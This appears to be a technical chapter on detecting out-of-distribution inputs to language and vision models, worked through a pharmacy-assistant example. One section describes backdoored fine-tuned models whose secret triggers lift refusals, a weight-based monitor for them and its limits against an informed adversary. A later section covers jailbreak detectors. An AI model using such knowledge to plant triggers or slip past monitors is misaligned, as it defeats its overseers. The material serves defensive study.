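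### Tokens that barely occurred in training

In language models, the traces are easiest to read for single tokens. Developers fix a tokenizer's vocabulary before training the model, usually using a separate, smaller body of text, so some tokens rarely or never occur in the model's training data. A famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that caused some models to produce garbled or unrelated replies. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find such tokens from the model's weights.

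The model represents each token by a row of numbers called an embedding. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Learning counteracts this shrinkage for tokens that occur in the training data, but the embedding of an absent token drifts towards zero. The length of the embedding, ‖eᵢ‖, is therefore a familiarity score, and a short embedding suggests that the token was absent from training.

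Some models use one table of embeddings for both input and output. In those models, training pushes all the unused tokens in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and rank the vocabulary by cosine distance:

1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance is suspicious here. In either case, they take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompt the model to repeat each token. If the model never gives a token a probability of at least 1%, they count that token as confirmed.

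Because OLMo v1.7's training data is public, Land and Bartolo could check the scores against how often each token occurred in it. The scores tracked this frequency across ten orders of magnitude. Prompting the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and prompting it with only the 993 most suspicious tokens found 175 of those 191.

Every model tested had under-trained tokens, which typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer came from the same data as the model, had 10 confirmed tokens, while Llama 3 8B had 556 and Gemma 2B had 3,161. Some tokens came from a single document. Several in StarCoder2, a coding model, came from one file of solutions to a word game, sorted by Swiss German dialect.

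The weights of commercial models are not available, so Land and Bartolo used a cruder test, asking the models to repeat suspicious strings exactly. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o failed on many strings that had caused trouble in open models with the same tokenizer. Some candidates from Claude 2's tokenizer caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 family. All these models are now old, and a new list of bad tokens is needed whenever the tokenizer changes.

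A filter that flags any message containing a token on such a list takes very little compute. But it cannot detect a strange combination of common tokens, and all four messages to the pharmacy probably consist of common tokens. We can't learn much about Swahili from the token frequencies either, because it uses the Latin alphabet and shares many word fragments with other languages. Frequencies would be more informative for a language with its own script.

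### Directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights

Many organisations run a model that someone else has fine-tuned from a public base model, without access to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuner may have planted a backdoor, meaning that the model drops its usual refusals when a secret trigger phrase appears. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for such changes by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones:

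ΔW = W_post − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The sum on the right is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts ordered by size σᵢ. Each uᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output.

The monitor, WeightWatch, keeps the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer. While the model processes ordinary traffic, it computes the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. It then flags any input that produces a value outside a recorded range, and widens the range to include that value.

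This rule bounds the false positive rate. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of having the lowest value on a given direction and a 1/n chance of having the highest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. WeightWatch skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations, with one range per direction, the bound is about 5%. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates below 1% for backdoored models, presumably because the same few inputs are extreme on many directions at once.

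Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, using public chat logs as the ordinary traffic. The monitor flagged more than 99% of the conversations that contained a trigger in seven of them, and 93% in an eighth. BEAT, an earlier detector that uses only the model's outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% on five of the models at a false positive rate of 2%. They point out that their traffic was more varied than the traffic in BEAT's own evaluation, which made detection harder.

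The ninth model had several alternative triggers, and the monitor flagged only 67% of its triggered conversations. Their summary of "93% to 100%" leaves this case out. They suggest that the triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in ordinary traffic. That can't be the whole explanation. In a repeat with made-up trigger words, the share flagged before the model began to reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the overall share rose only to 70%.

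WeightWatch also detected questions about topics that developers had tried to remove from a model by fine-tuning. It detected 91% of these questions for a model meant to forget Harry Potter and 36% for one meant to forget hazardous biology and computer security.

A trigger phrase is not OOD in the usual sense, because it was in the fine-tuning data. The monitor flags it because it activates something that ordinary traffic does not. The method therefore uses the traffic that sets the ranges as a reference, and it will not flag a trigger that appeared in that traffic. The method also needs the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. They add that the method would not withstand an adversary who knows about it.

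The directions are also not a complete list of what was in the fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model label each direction in OLMo 7B from the conversations that scored highest and lowest on it. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the samples they drew from the model's fine-tuning data, but none of the labels mentioned politics. Emoji-related material made up only about 0.1% of the data, yet it had one direction. The weights reflect how training changed the model, and some data change it very little.

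### Testing whether a text was in the training set

A more direct approach, called membership inference, tests whether the model trained on a particular text. Researchers developed it to study privacy. The simplest test uses the model's loss on the text, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and classifies texts with a low loss as training texts. AUROC here measures how well a test ranks training texts above unseen ones. If these tests worked well enough, an operator could run them on many texts to reconstruct what the developer does not disclose about the training data.

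Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five such attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. AUROC was below 0.6 for almost every kind of text, but reached about 0.7 for code from GitHub. They gave two main reasons for the low scores. Developers usually train large models with only about one pass over an enormous dataset, so a single text leaves little trace. Unseen texts also share a lot of wording with training texts.

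Earlier papers reported much better results, around 0.8, but their benchmarks were faulty. A popular one used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles from after the model's release as non-members, so a detector could do well by recognising the date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5% by only counting words, without querying the model.

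Wang and colleagues removed this shortcut by using a model saved partway through training. The developers of Pythia had shuffled the data, so the texts used just before and after that point come from the same distribution, but only the earlier ones are members. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six tests was significantly better than chance. The plain loss had an AUROC between 0.506 and 0.513.

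Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members for date, quality and vocabulary, and tested OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The results were a little better, with the best of 15 tests that need no labelled examples averaging an AUROC of 0.68. That test divides a text's loss by its compressed size, which corrects for repetitive texts being easy to predict. Perplexity averaged 0.65 overall but only 0.56 on pre-training text. Much of the difference comes from curated maths problems, which were far easier to detect than other data. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42, so a test that scores well on poorly matched texts may be measuring something other than membership.

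These tests are cheap, which raises the question of whether a more expensive one would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to find out. For each attack they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the same pool of text. Any given text is then in the training set of about half of them. The test compares the target model's loss on the text with the losses of both groups:

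Λ(x) = p(loss | trained on x) / p(loss | not trained on x)

A ratio well above 1 suggests membership.

With one pass through the data and a standard ratio of data to model size, AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with no steady trend by size. Repetition raised AUROC substantially, from 0.620 to 0.744 for a 44-million-parameter model trained with two passes through half the data. A 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

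Verdicts on single texts were unstable. For many training texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and the verdict could flip when Hayes and colleagues changed only the random order of the training data. Even among the 1,000 texts that looked most like members, 287 were not members.

Hayes and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute could achieve in this setting. It isn't clear how far the results carry over to commercial models, which are much larger. *OLMo-Detect* found improvement up to 13 billion parameters and little beyond that. Either way, the strong test is of no use to the pharmacy, because it requires 128 training runs on text from the same pool as the target's training data, and an operator with that pool would hardly need the test.

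Some newer methods test whole datasets instead of single texts. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that adds up the weak signals from all the texts in a dataset to decide whether the dataset as a whole was in training. The pharmacy could in principle use this to check whether a collection of Swahili health leaflets was in the training data, but it would need a matching collection that certainly was not.

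### Why perfect membership tests would not be enough

Even a perfect membership test would most likely return "no" for all four of the pharmacy's messages, because customers have only just typed them. A training set is a finite sample, and almost everything a model processes in use is new to it. A distribution also covers texts that nobody has written yet, so the English dosage question can be new and still be ordinary under any distribution that includes health advice.

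Unseen texts can share much of their wording with the training data. Duan and colleagues took texts held back from Pythia's training data and measured what share of their seven-word sequences also occurred in that data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles, 41.0% for biomedical papers and 76.9% for code. They also changed a few words in texts that had been in training, and the tests often classified these near-copies as unseen with more confidence than texts that really were unseen. This result is awkward for privacy research and worse for OOD detection, because a filter should treat a text and its near-copy alike.

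A text can also be in the training data without being typical of it. A web crawl contains pages of broken code and scrambled text, and a perfect membership test would classify them as members.

The operator cannot find the members by trial and error, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens. The operator can test only texts already at hand, and the share of these that are members depends on how the operator collected them.

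With a perfect membership test, the operator could take random pages from a public web archive and keep the members. These would be a sample of one part of the training data, large enough to compute a centre and a covariance matrix. Existing tests are too weak for that. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, half of all texts were members, and selecting the 1,000 highest-scoring texts raised the share to 71%. If only one page in ten had been a member, the same threshold would have raised the share to about 22%. The other 78% would be pages the developer never used, so the sample would differ little from an ordinary sample of the archive. Even a perfect sample would come from a corpus too broad to distinguish the pharmacy's business from anything else.

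### With an API only, and with open weights

An operator with API access can always sample several answers and compare them. This makes most sense for questions with one right answer, such as the interval between two doses, and the pharmacy could send the message to a pharmacist when the answers disagree. The operator can compute the rented model's perplexity only if the service returns probabilities for the tokens of the customer's message, and a service may return them only for the tokens it generates. The pharmacy could instead compute perplexity with a small open model. That would catch garbled messages, but it would not show how well the rented model handles Swahili, because it measures what is familiar to the small model. If the tokenizer is public, the operator can also check whether the rented model can repeat suspicious strings.

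Open weights make more of the methods practical. The operator can list the under-trained tokens once, before launch, and then strip or flag them in inputs. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, comparing their weights is worthwhile, especially when the fine-tuned model comes from an unknown source. For an older image classifier whose training images are gone, C2IR can provide a working detector for images that look clearly different from them.

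Together, these methods flag at most the Swahili question among the pharmacy's four messages. The tax return and the forged prescription are fluent English made of common tokens, and the model may well answer each consistently.

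## Building a stand-in reference from data

The pharmacy has never seen the developer's corpus, but it can use its own records in place of the training data. It can take several thousand old messages that staff were glad to answer and use them to compute a centre or a covariance matrix, or to find a nearest neighbour.

A flag then means that a message differs from the old messages, regardless of what the model learned in training. The tax return becomes OOD, although the model may know a lot about tax. The Swahili question becomes in-distribution if the sample contains enough Swahili, even if the model gets doses wrong in Swahili. This also solves the access problem. The reference no longer depends on the rented model, so the pharmacy can run the filter on a small open-weight model of its own.

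### Comparing the probabilities of two models

The ratio that Zhang and colleagues used is now within the pharmacy's reach. The pharmacy takes an open base model, fine-tunes a copy of it on the old messages, and scores each new message by the difference in log-probability:

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose the English dosage question has a log-probability of −60 under the base model and −40 under the fine-tuned copy. Its score is −20, so fine-tuning made the question e²⁰ times, or about 485 million times, more probable. The tax message has log-probabilities of −60 and −62, so its score is +2. With a threshold of 0, the filter accepts the first message and flags the second, although both are equally probable under the base model.

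The subtraction removes most of what makes a text hard to predict in general. A random order number of eight characters, each with a probability of 1/36, adds about −28.7 to the log-probability under both models, so it adds nothing to the score. Rare surnames and odd spellings also cancel if fine-tuning did not make them easier to predict. Length does not cancel completely. Each token in a long, ordinary message adds a little evidence, so the message may reach −50, while "Open Sunday?" may only reach −3.

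The ratio's near-perfect result with newsgroup posts as the reference also held on five more sets of OOD text, but cases where the OOD text resembles the training text are more informative. In one, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on requests to a voice assistant about music, books and films, and used requests about weather and restaurant bookings as OOD. The ratio scored 0.993, compared with 0.912 for the plain probability of the text. On CLINC150, a collection of short requests with 150 different purposes and a set of requests that fit none of them, the ratio scored 0.917 and the plain probability 0.821.

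The ratio treats the base model as a description of the unwanted inputs, so it works best when those inputs are ordinary language on other subjects. On a set of spam text messages, it had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for plain probability. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Both models assign such words low probability, so the subtraction removes that signal. On the Enron collection of emails, the ratio did better, with 0.991 compared with 0.721 for plain probability. When Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on examples of spam, the ratio's AUROC on the text messages rose to 1.000. The ratio would miss garbled messages to the pharmacy for the same reason it missed misspelled spam, so perplexity remains useful beside it.

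A ready-made fine-tuned model may not work as the second model. Zhang and colleagues tried MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 that others had fine-tuned to solve maths problems, with school maths questions as the reference. Against two sets of general-knowledge questions, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC between 0.05 and 0.11, so it ranked nearly everything the wrong way round. They attribute this to the questions being short. Another likely reason is that MetaMath was trained to write answers, not to predict questions.

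They then let the model answer and computed the ratio on its answer. MetaMath tends to do arithmetic whatever the question. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it divided 30 states by 50. But the AUROC on the answers was only 0.50 to 0.55, and one value was 0.496, although the paper states that all of them exceed 0.5. With a model fine-tuned on law, the same score reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.91. The pharmacy should therefore fine-tune on the text of its customers' messages, because that is what the filter will score.

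The ratio should catch the tax return, but it may miss the forged prescription because that message shares much of its vocabulary with the old ones. If 30 ordinary tokens lower the score by 0.5 each and three tokens about copying a signature raise it by 3 each, the total is −6 and the filter accepts the message.

### Distances on a frozen model

Fine-tuning takes some work, and the pharmacy would have to repeat it whenever the sample changed. It could instead leave an open model unchanged, or "frozen", and measure how far the activations of a new message lie from those of the old messages.

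Earlier research on BERT-generation models, from around 2018 to 2020, found that fine-tuning helped detect semantic shifts but hurt detection of other shifts. Figures quoted in later papers only partly fit this. On CLINC150, where the shift is semantic, fine-tuning BERT raised the AUROC of one Mahalanobis score from 0.767 to as much as 0.821. On a far case, distinguishing newsgroup posts from sentence pairs in a reasoning test, distances in a frozen RoBERTa model reached an AUROC of 1.000, while four methods that fine-tuned the model reached 0.919 to 0.956. Training a network to tell newsgroups apart does little to preserve information about style and format. On another far case, however, BERT improved when its fine-tuning included text from outside the reference.

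Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, asked whether newer models still need fine-tuning. They tested 59 combinations of model and task, 51 with images and eight with text. For text, they averaged the activations of all tokens in each message and compared two detectors. The first is Mahalanobis distance with a single centre for the whole sample, which needs no labelled examples. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model (a network that learns to remove added noise) on the activations. This model estimates how steeply the density of the sample changes around a point and how sharply it curves there, and ReSCOPED flags points where the relation between the two is unusual.

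| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | Film reviews, Mahalanobis | Film reviews, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The figures are AUROCs. On CLINC150, larger models did better, and the largest beat the fine-tuned versions of BERT. On the film reviews, with text from other sources as OOD, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better with BERT than with any Qwen3 model, so scale did not help there. The gap between the two detectors almost disappeared at 4 billion parameters. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of detector. The image results support this conclusion, but for text it depends on two datasets and three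 sizes of one model family.

For the pharmacy, this is a reason to start with the simplest distance. Speed is no obstacle either, since even ReSCOPED added only about 5.4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card once the 4-billion-parameter model had read the message. An operator can compute the score before the model starts writing its reply.

### What averaging over tokens hides

Averaging the activations of all the tokens in a message can erase the difference between in-distribution and OOD messages. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows this with messages of two tokens and two activations per token. In-distribution messages have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD messages have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The average is close to (0, 0) in every case, so no distance between averages can separate the two groups.

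AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. Each uses a direction wⱼ, which the method learns from the acceptable examples alone, and gives more weight to tokens that point in that direction:

z̄ⱼ = Σₜ aₜⱼ zₜ, with aₜⱼ proportional to exp(β wⱼᵀzₜ)

s(x) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz̄ⱼ − wⱼᵀμⱼ)²

Here zₜ is the activation vector of token t, and μⱼ is the same kind of weighted average over all tokens in the sample. β controls how selective the weights are. If β is 0, every token counts equally, and with as many directions as activations the score becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the toy example, with the single direction (1, 1) and a large β, nearly all the weight in an in-distribution message goes to the token at (1, 1). Its wᵀz is 2, the same as the weighted average over the sample, so the score is 0. In an OOD message, wᵀz is 0 for both tokens, so the score is (0 − 2)², or 4.

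Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a frozen model that summarises BBC news articles, using 100,000 of those articles as the reference. The hardest OOD set was articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Such a shift can matter, because earlier researchers found that a summariser trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Mahalanobis distance on plain averages had an AUROC of 0.690, compared with 0.975 for AP-OOD. At a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, Mahalanobis distance also accepted 92% of the articles from the other publishers, while AP-OOD accepted 13%.

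AP-OOD did less well on English-to-French translation. Averaged over eight OOD sets, it still accepted 75% of the OOD sentences when it scored the model's input and 70% when it scored the output. The other methods did worse, but AP-OOD was still useless as a safeguard here. Most of the evidence also comes from models that read a whole text and then convert it into another. The only test on a model that continues text, as chatbots do, used Pythia with 160 million parameters.

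A forger may surround one request for a copied signature with several ordinary questions about antibiotics. The pharmacy would have to test whether directions learned only from harmless messages would pick out that request.

### Following features from layer to layer

If the filter rejects a customer's message, staff see a large distance but no reason for it. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, try to make the reason readable with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original activations. Each position in the list is a "feature", and many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as financial transactions.

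Their filter compares how features follow one another through the layers of the language model:

1. Run the message through the model, convert the activations at every layer into features, and average over the tokens. Drop features that are common in all kinds of text and keep the ten strongest at each layer.

2. For the sample of acceptable messages, count C(i, j), how often feature i at one layer occurs together with feature j at the next, and estimate

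   p(j | i) = [C(i, j) + α] / [N(i) + αD]

   where N(i) is the total count for feature i, D is the number of features and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero.

3. Score a new message by the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers.

Suppose a feature for medicine names is active in 600 of the pharmacy's messages. With ten features kept at the next layer, N(i) is 6,000. A feature for lengths of time follows it in 300 of those 600 messages. With D = 16,000 and α = 1, that pair has a probability of 301/22,000 and contributes about 4.3 to the average. A feature for tax forms that never followed it contributes ln 22,000, or about 10.0.

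Shaheen and Mendelson compared their filter with the likelihood ratio, using the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. On news articles, with one of four subjects as the reference and the other three as OOD, their filter was clearly better. With the smaller model, it had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98, against 0.73 to 0.82 for the ratio. On far cases the ratio was better, with AUROCs of 0.998 or more against 0.917 to 0.985 for the filter. They did not compare the filter with Mahalanobis distance, the simpler alternative for an operator who wants to avoid fine-tuning.

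The filter's errors are easier to inspect than those of a distance measure. When business news was the reference, the technology articles that the filter accepted most readily were often about company earnings. One, which an editor might also have filed under business, reported a computer maker's quarterly loss. The features behind its score had labels about acquisitions and financial reporting.

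Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the weakness on CLINC150 arises because its 150 purposes are too finely divided for the features to distinguish, so many different requests activate the same features. The results for all the methods on this dataset give some idea of what the pharmacy could expect on short requests.

| Method | Model | AUROC on CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | 0.917 |
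| Likelihood ratio (Shaheen and Mendelson) | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 0.866 and 0.849 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one centre (Barkley and colleagues) | Qwen3 4B | 0.903 |
| Feature transitions (Shaheen and Mendelson) | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 0.739 and 0.836 |

Two laboratories' scores for the same ratio differ by 0.05 or more, so small differences between the methods mean little. Zhang and colleagues got a larger gain from an older Mahalanobis method that uses the 150 purposes as class labels, which reached 0.982. On voice-assistant requests with only five classes, the labelled method did slightly worse than the ratio, so labels seem to help mainly when there are many kinds of acceptable message.

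### Generated outsiders

All of these filters learn only from acceptable messages. If the pharmacy also had examples of messages to reject, it could train an ordinary classifier. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, use a language model to write such examples. For near-OOD examples, they show Llama 3 70B in-distribution texts and ask for texts from the same field that belong to a different class. For far-OOD examples, the model first writes a few seed texts from another field and then imitates them. After removing broken and repetitive texts, they train a smaller model to sort inputs into the original classes plus one OOD class.

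They measured the share of real OOD inputs that got through at a threshold accepting 95% of in-distribution inputs.

| Reference | OOD inputs | Best older score | Trained on generated examples | Trained on real OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Programming tasks | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
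| Online comments | Statements about social groups, some hateful | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chat replies, one category of harm | Replies from other categories, first set | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Chat replies, one category of harm | Replies from other categories, second set | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Older scores, such as maximum softmax probability, are easy to beat because they use a classifier that has seen no OOD examples, so the comparison with real examples is more useful. Generated maths problems work as well as real ones, because any maths problem looks unlike an online comment. The more the OOD inputs resemble the reference, the worse generated examples do compared with real ones. In the fifth row, adding the extra class also reduced accuracy on the original task from 83.5% to 68.9%.

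It is also unclear how an operator would decide what the generator should write. Abbas and colleagues made different synthetic sets for different tests, such as synthetic maths problems for the test on maths problems, but an operator doesn't know in advance what inputs will arrive. In one of their experiments, a classifier trained on generated hate speech and generated maths problems also caught every programming task. That result is more reassuring, but code and maths are both very different from online comments. Hofmann and colleagues raise the same concern about any auxiliary examples of OOD text, because these examples determine where the boundary lies.

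The pharmacy could easily generate tax questions, requests for homework help and holiday plans, but it would have more trouble generating what real forgers write. A language model might produce explicit requests for help with forgery, while a real forger may ask how a doctor's stamp usually looks.

### When the sample is too narrow

A filter fitted only to acceptable examples treats every new kind of acceptable message as suspicious. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) examines this problem in detecting inputs designed to make models that take both images and text ignore their safety rules. The researchers first built two one-class detectors, which are fitted to harmless inputs alone, using 414 examples from a single dataset and activations from a middle layer of the model. Against three collections of attacks,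 Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.994 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.964, compared with 0.955 for the best earlier method.

These excellent results came from a test whose harmless inputs were the remaining fifth of the same dataset, so a detector could score almost perfectly by recognising that dataset and rejecting everything else. When harmless inputs came from sources absent from the sample, one-class detectors often confused them with attacks. The researchers describe this as mistaking a change of distribution for malicious intent. A pharmacy that tests its filter only on more messages from the same logs would get the same misleadingly high scores, and would discover the problem only when a customer wrote in a language missing from the logs, such as Swahili.

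Their remedy is to add malicious examples and score each input by the difference between two distances:

s(x) = (distance to the nearest harmless group) − (distance to the nearest malicious group)

Suppose the sample contains only English. The Swahili question is 9 units from the harmless messages and 12 from the known forgeries, while a new forgery is 8 from the harmless messages and 3 from the known forgeries. A one-class filter, which uses only the distance from the harmless messages, ranks the Swahili question as more suspicious than the forgery. Subtracting the distance to the known forgeries corrects the order, giving −3 for the Swahili question and +5 for the forgery. To choose the layer, the researchers used pairs of harmless and harmful prompts with almost identical wording, so that a difference in subject could not affect the choice. The method again requires examples of what to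 reject, which future ones may not resemble. It also tests whether a message looks malicious rather than whether it belongs to the pharmacy's business, and the tax return may be far from both groups.

### Collecting the pharmacy's sample

The choice of messages probably matters more than the choice among these scores. The pharmacy could proceed as follows.

1. Before reading the logs, list the kinds of message the assistant should accept. Subject is only part of this. The list should also cover languages, bad spelling, very short messages, text pasted from a leaflet, and complaints.

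2. Draw messages for each kind separately. A random sample of n messages misses a kind that makes up a share p of the traffic with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one message in 500 is in Swahili, a random sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 2,000 contains about four on average.

3. Ask a pharmacist to read the sample and remove anything the assistant should not answer. Old logs may contain requests from forgers, and a filter fitted to them would accept more of the same.

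4. Replace names, addresses and prescription numbers with invented ones of the same form. Blank placeholders would protect customers equally well, but then every live message with a real name in it would differ from the sample.

5. Fill the gaps with new messages from people who speak the language or have the problem in question. Machine translations of the English messages would be tidier than what customers type. Before adding a language, check the assistant's answers in it, because the filter will no longer give any warning that the model handles it badly.

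6. Label each message with its kind, such as dosage, side effects or opening hours. Labels allow a separate centre for each kind, provided that there are enough messages. A covariance matrix for 2,560 activations, the number in Qwen3 4B, needs at least 2,561 messages before anyone can invert it. With fewer, the pharmacy can share one matrix among all the kinds and add a small constant to its diagonal, as Barkley and colleagues do with their single matrix.

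7. Set some messages of every kind aside for choosing the threshold. Then leave one whole kind out, fit the filter to the rest and count how many of the missing kind it flags. Repeating this for each kind gives an estimate of how the filter will treat acceptable messages that nobody thought of.

8. Keep adding to the sample as new medicines and new worries appear. The additions should include flagged messages that staff judged acceptable, since a sample that grows only from accepted messages never gets any wider.

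## Using a written description of the task as the reference

Before a pharmacy opens its assistant to the public, it has no past messages to use as a reference. But it knows what the assistant is for, so it can write a description of the task and compare each input with that. Researchers first developed this approach for images, using models that measure how well a phrase fits a picture.

### Matching pictures to class names

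CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks. One turns a picture into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on a large collection of captioned pictures, so that each picture's vector is close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well the text fits the picture. To classify a picture, the operator writes a phrase such as "This is a dog" for each class and picks the phrase with the highest similarity to the picture.

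"Zero-shot" OOD detection means the operator supplies the class names but no in-distribution pictures. CLIP's training data may include thousands of pictures of dogs, but the list of names alone defines the reference, and the operator can change it by editing the list.

ZOC, an early method from 2022, trains a caption generator to suggest other labels for each picture and checks whether they fit better than the class names. Maximum concept matching (MCM), from the same year, applies maximum softmax probability to the similarities. The softmax turns K similarities into shares that add up to one:

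pᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

where cᵢ is the picture's similarity to class name i and τ is a constant called the temperature. The MCM score is 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ. Its weakness is that the shares depend only on the differences between similarities. A picture with similarities of 0.28 and 0.20 to two class names gets the same score as one with 0.18 and 0.10, although the second picture fits both names badly.

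CLIPN (2023) adds a second text network that represents the absence of a class, as in "a photo without a dog". It needs no in-distribution images, but it requires training the extra network, and later papers disagree on whether to call it zero-shot.

### Words for everything else

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegLabel, which adds thousands of unrelated words to the list of class names so that a picture outside the classes has something else to match.

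1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database of English.

2. Use CLIP's text network to compute each word's similarity to every class name. Rank the words by their similarity to the class names, ignoring the closest 5% of names for each word so that one unusual class cannot rule out a useful word.

3. Keep the 10,000 least similar words as "negative labels".

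4. For each picture, compute the share of the softmax weight that falls on the class names:

   share(x) = Σᵢ exp(cᵢ / τ) / [Σᵢ exp(cᵢ / τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ / τ)]

   where nⱼ is the picture's similarity to negative label j. A low share is the warning sign, so s(x) = 1 − share(x).

Suppose there are two class names, with similarities of 0.28 and 0.20, and three negative labels, with 0.25, 0.22 and 0.21. With τ = 0.01, the class names have a combined weight of e²⁸ + e²⁰ and the negative labels e²⁵ + e²² + e²¹. Dividing everything by e²⁸ gives

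share(x) = 1.0003 / (1.0003 + 0.0498 + 0.0025 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.95

so the score is 0.05. If both class similarities fall by 0.10, which leaves the MCM score unchanged, the share drops below 0.001.

The low temperature matters because CLIP's similarities span a narrow range, typically about 0.3 for a matching text and 0.1 for a non-matching one. At a temperature of 1, the share in the example would be 0.40, the same as two of the five labels would get if the picture fitted all five equally.

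With 10,000 negative labels, a few will fit an in-distribution picture by accident. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the labels into 100 groups, compute the share for each group and average the results, so an accidental match affects only one group.

They also explain why so many words help. Suppose an in-distribution picture matches each negative label with a probability of 1% and an OOD picture with a probability of 1.5%. With 100 independent labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 1.5, and chance variation of about one match hides the difference. With 10,000 labels, they are 100 and 150, with standard deviations of 10 and 12. In practice, the gain is limited because words overlap in meaning and a longer list has to include words closer to the classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as the reference, AUROC rose from 0.916 with 1,000 negative labels to 0.942 with 10,000,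 then fell to 0.927 with 50,000. Choosing 10,000 words at random gave 0.920, so a large part of the benefit comes from having alternatives, even randomly chosen ones.

NegLabel also works well when the form of the pictures changes. It adds up the weight of all the class names, so confusing two breeds of dog does not hurt detection. When the in-distribution pictures were sketches of the ImageNet classes, NegLabel still had an AUROC of 0.936, while MCM's fell to 0.823.

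### When negative labels fit acceptable pictures

*NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes three ways negative labels cause false alarms. Its examples come from CSP, a 2024 extension of NegLabel that creates additional labels by joining adjectives to general nouns such as "creature" and "item".

Some negative labels are subcategories of a class. A picture of a daisy had a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy", which is an ImageNet class, but 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy". CLIP tends to give the more specific term a higher similarity. Ignoring the closest 5% of class names probably makes this worse, because a word can be almost a synonym of one class and still count as distant from the other 999.

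Proper nouns cause similar errors. A picture of a beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach", although it was not taken there. The third problem is that a picture can match several labels correctly. One picture of a bee on a flower had a similarity of 0.319 to the negative label "tickseed sunflower" and 0.302 to "bee".

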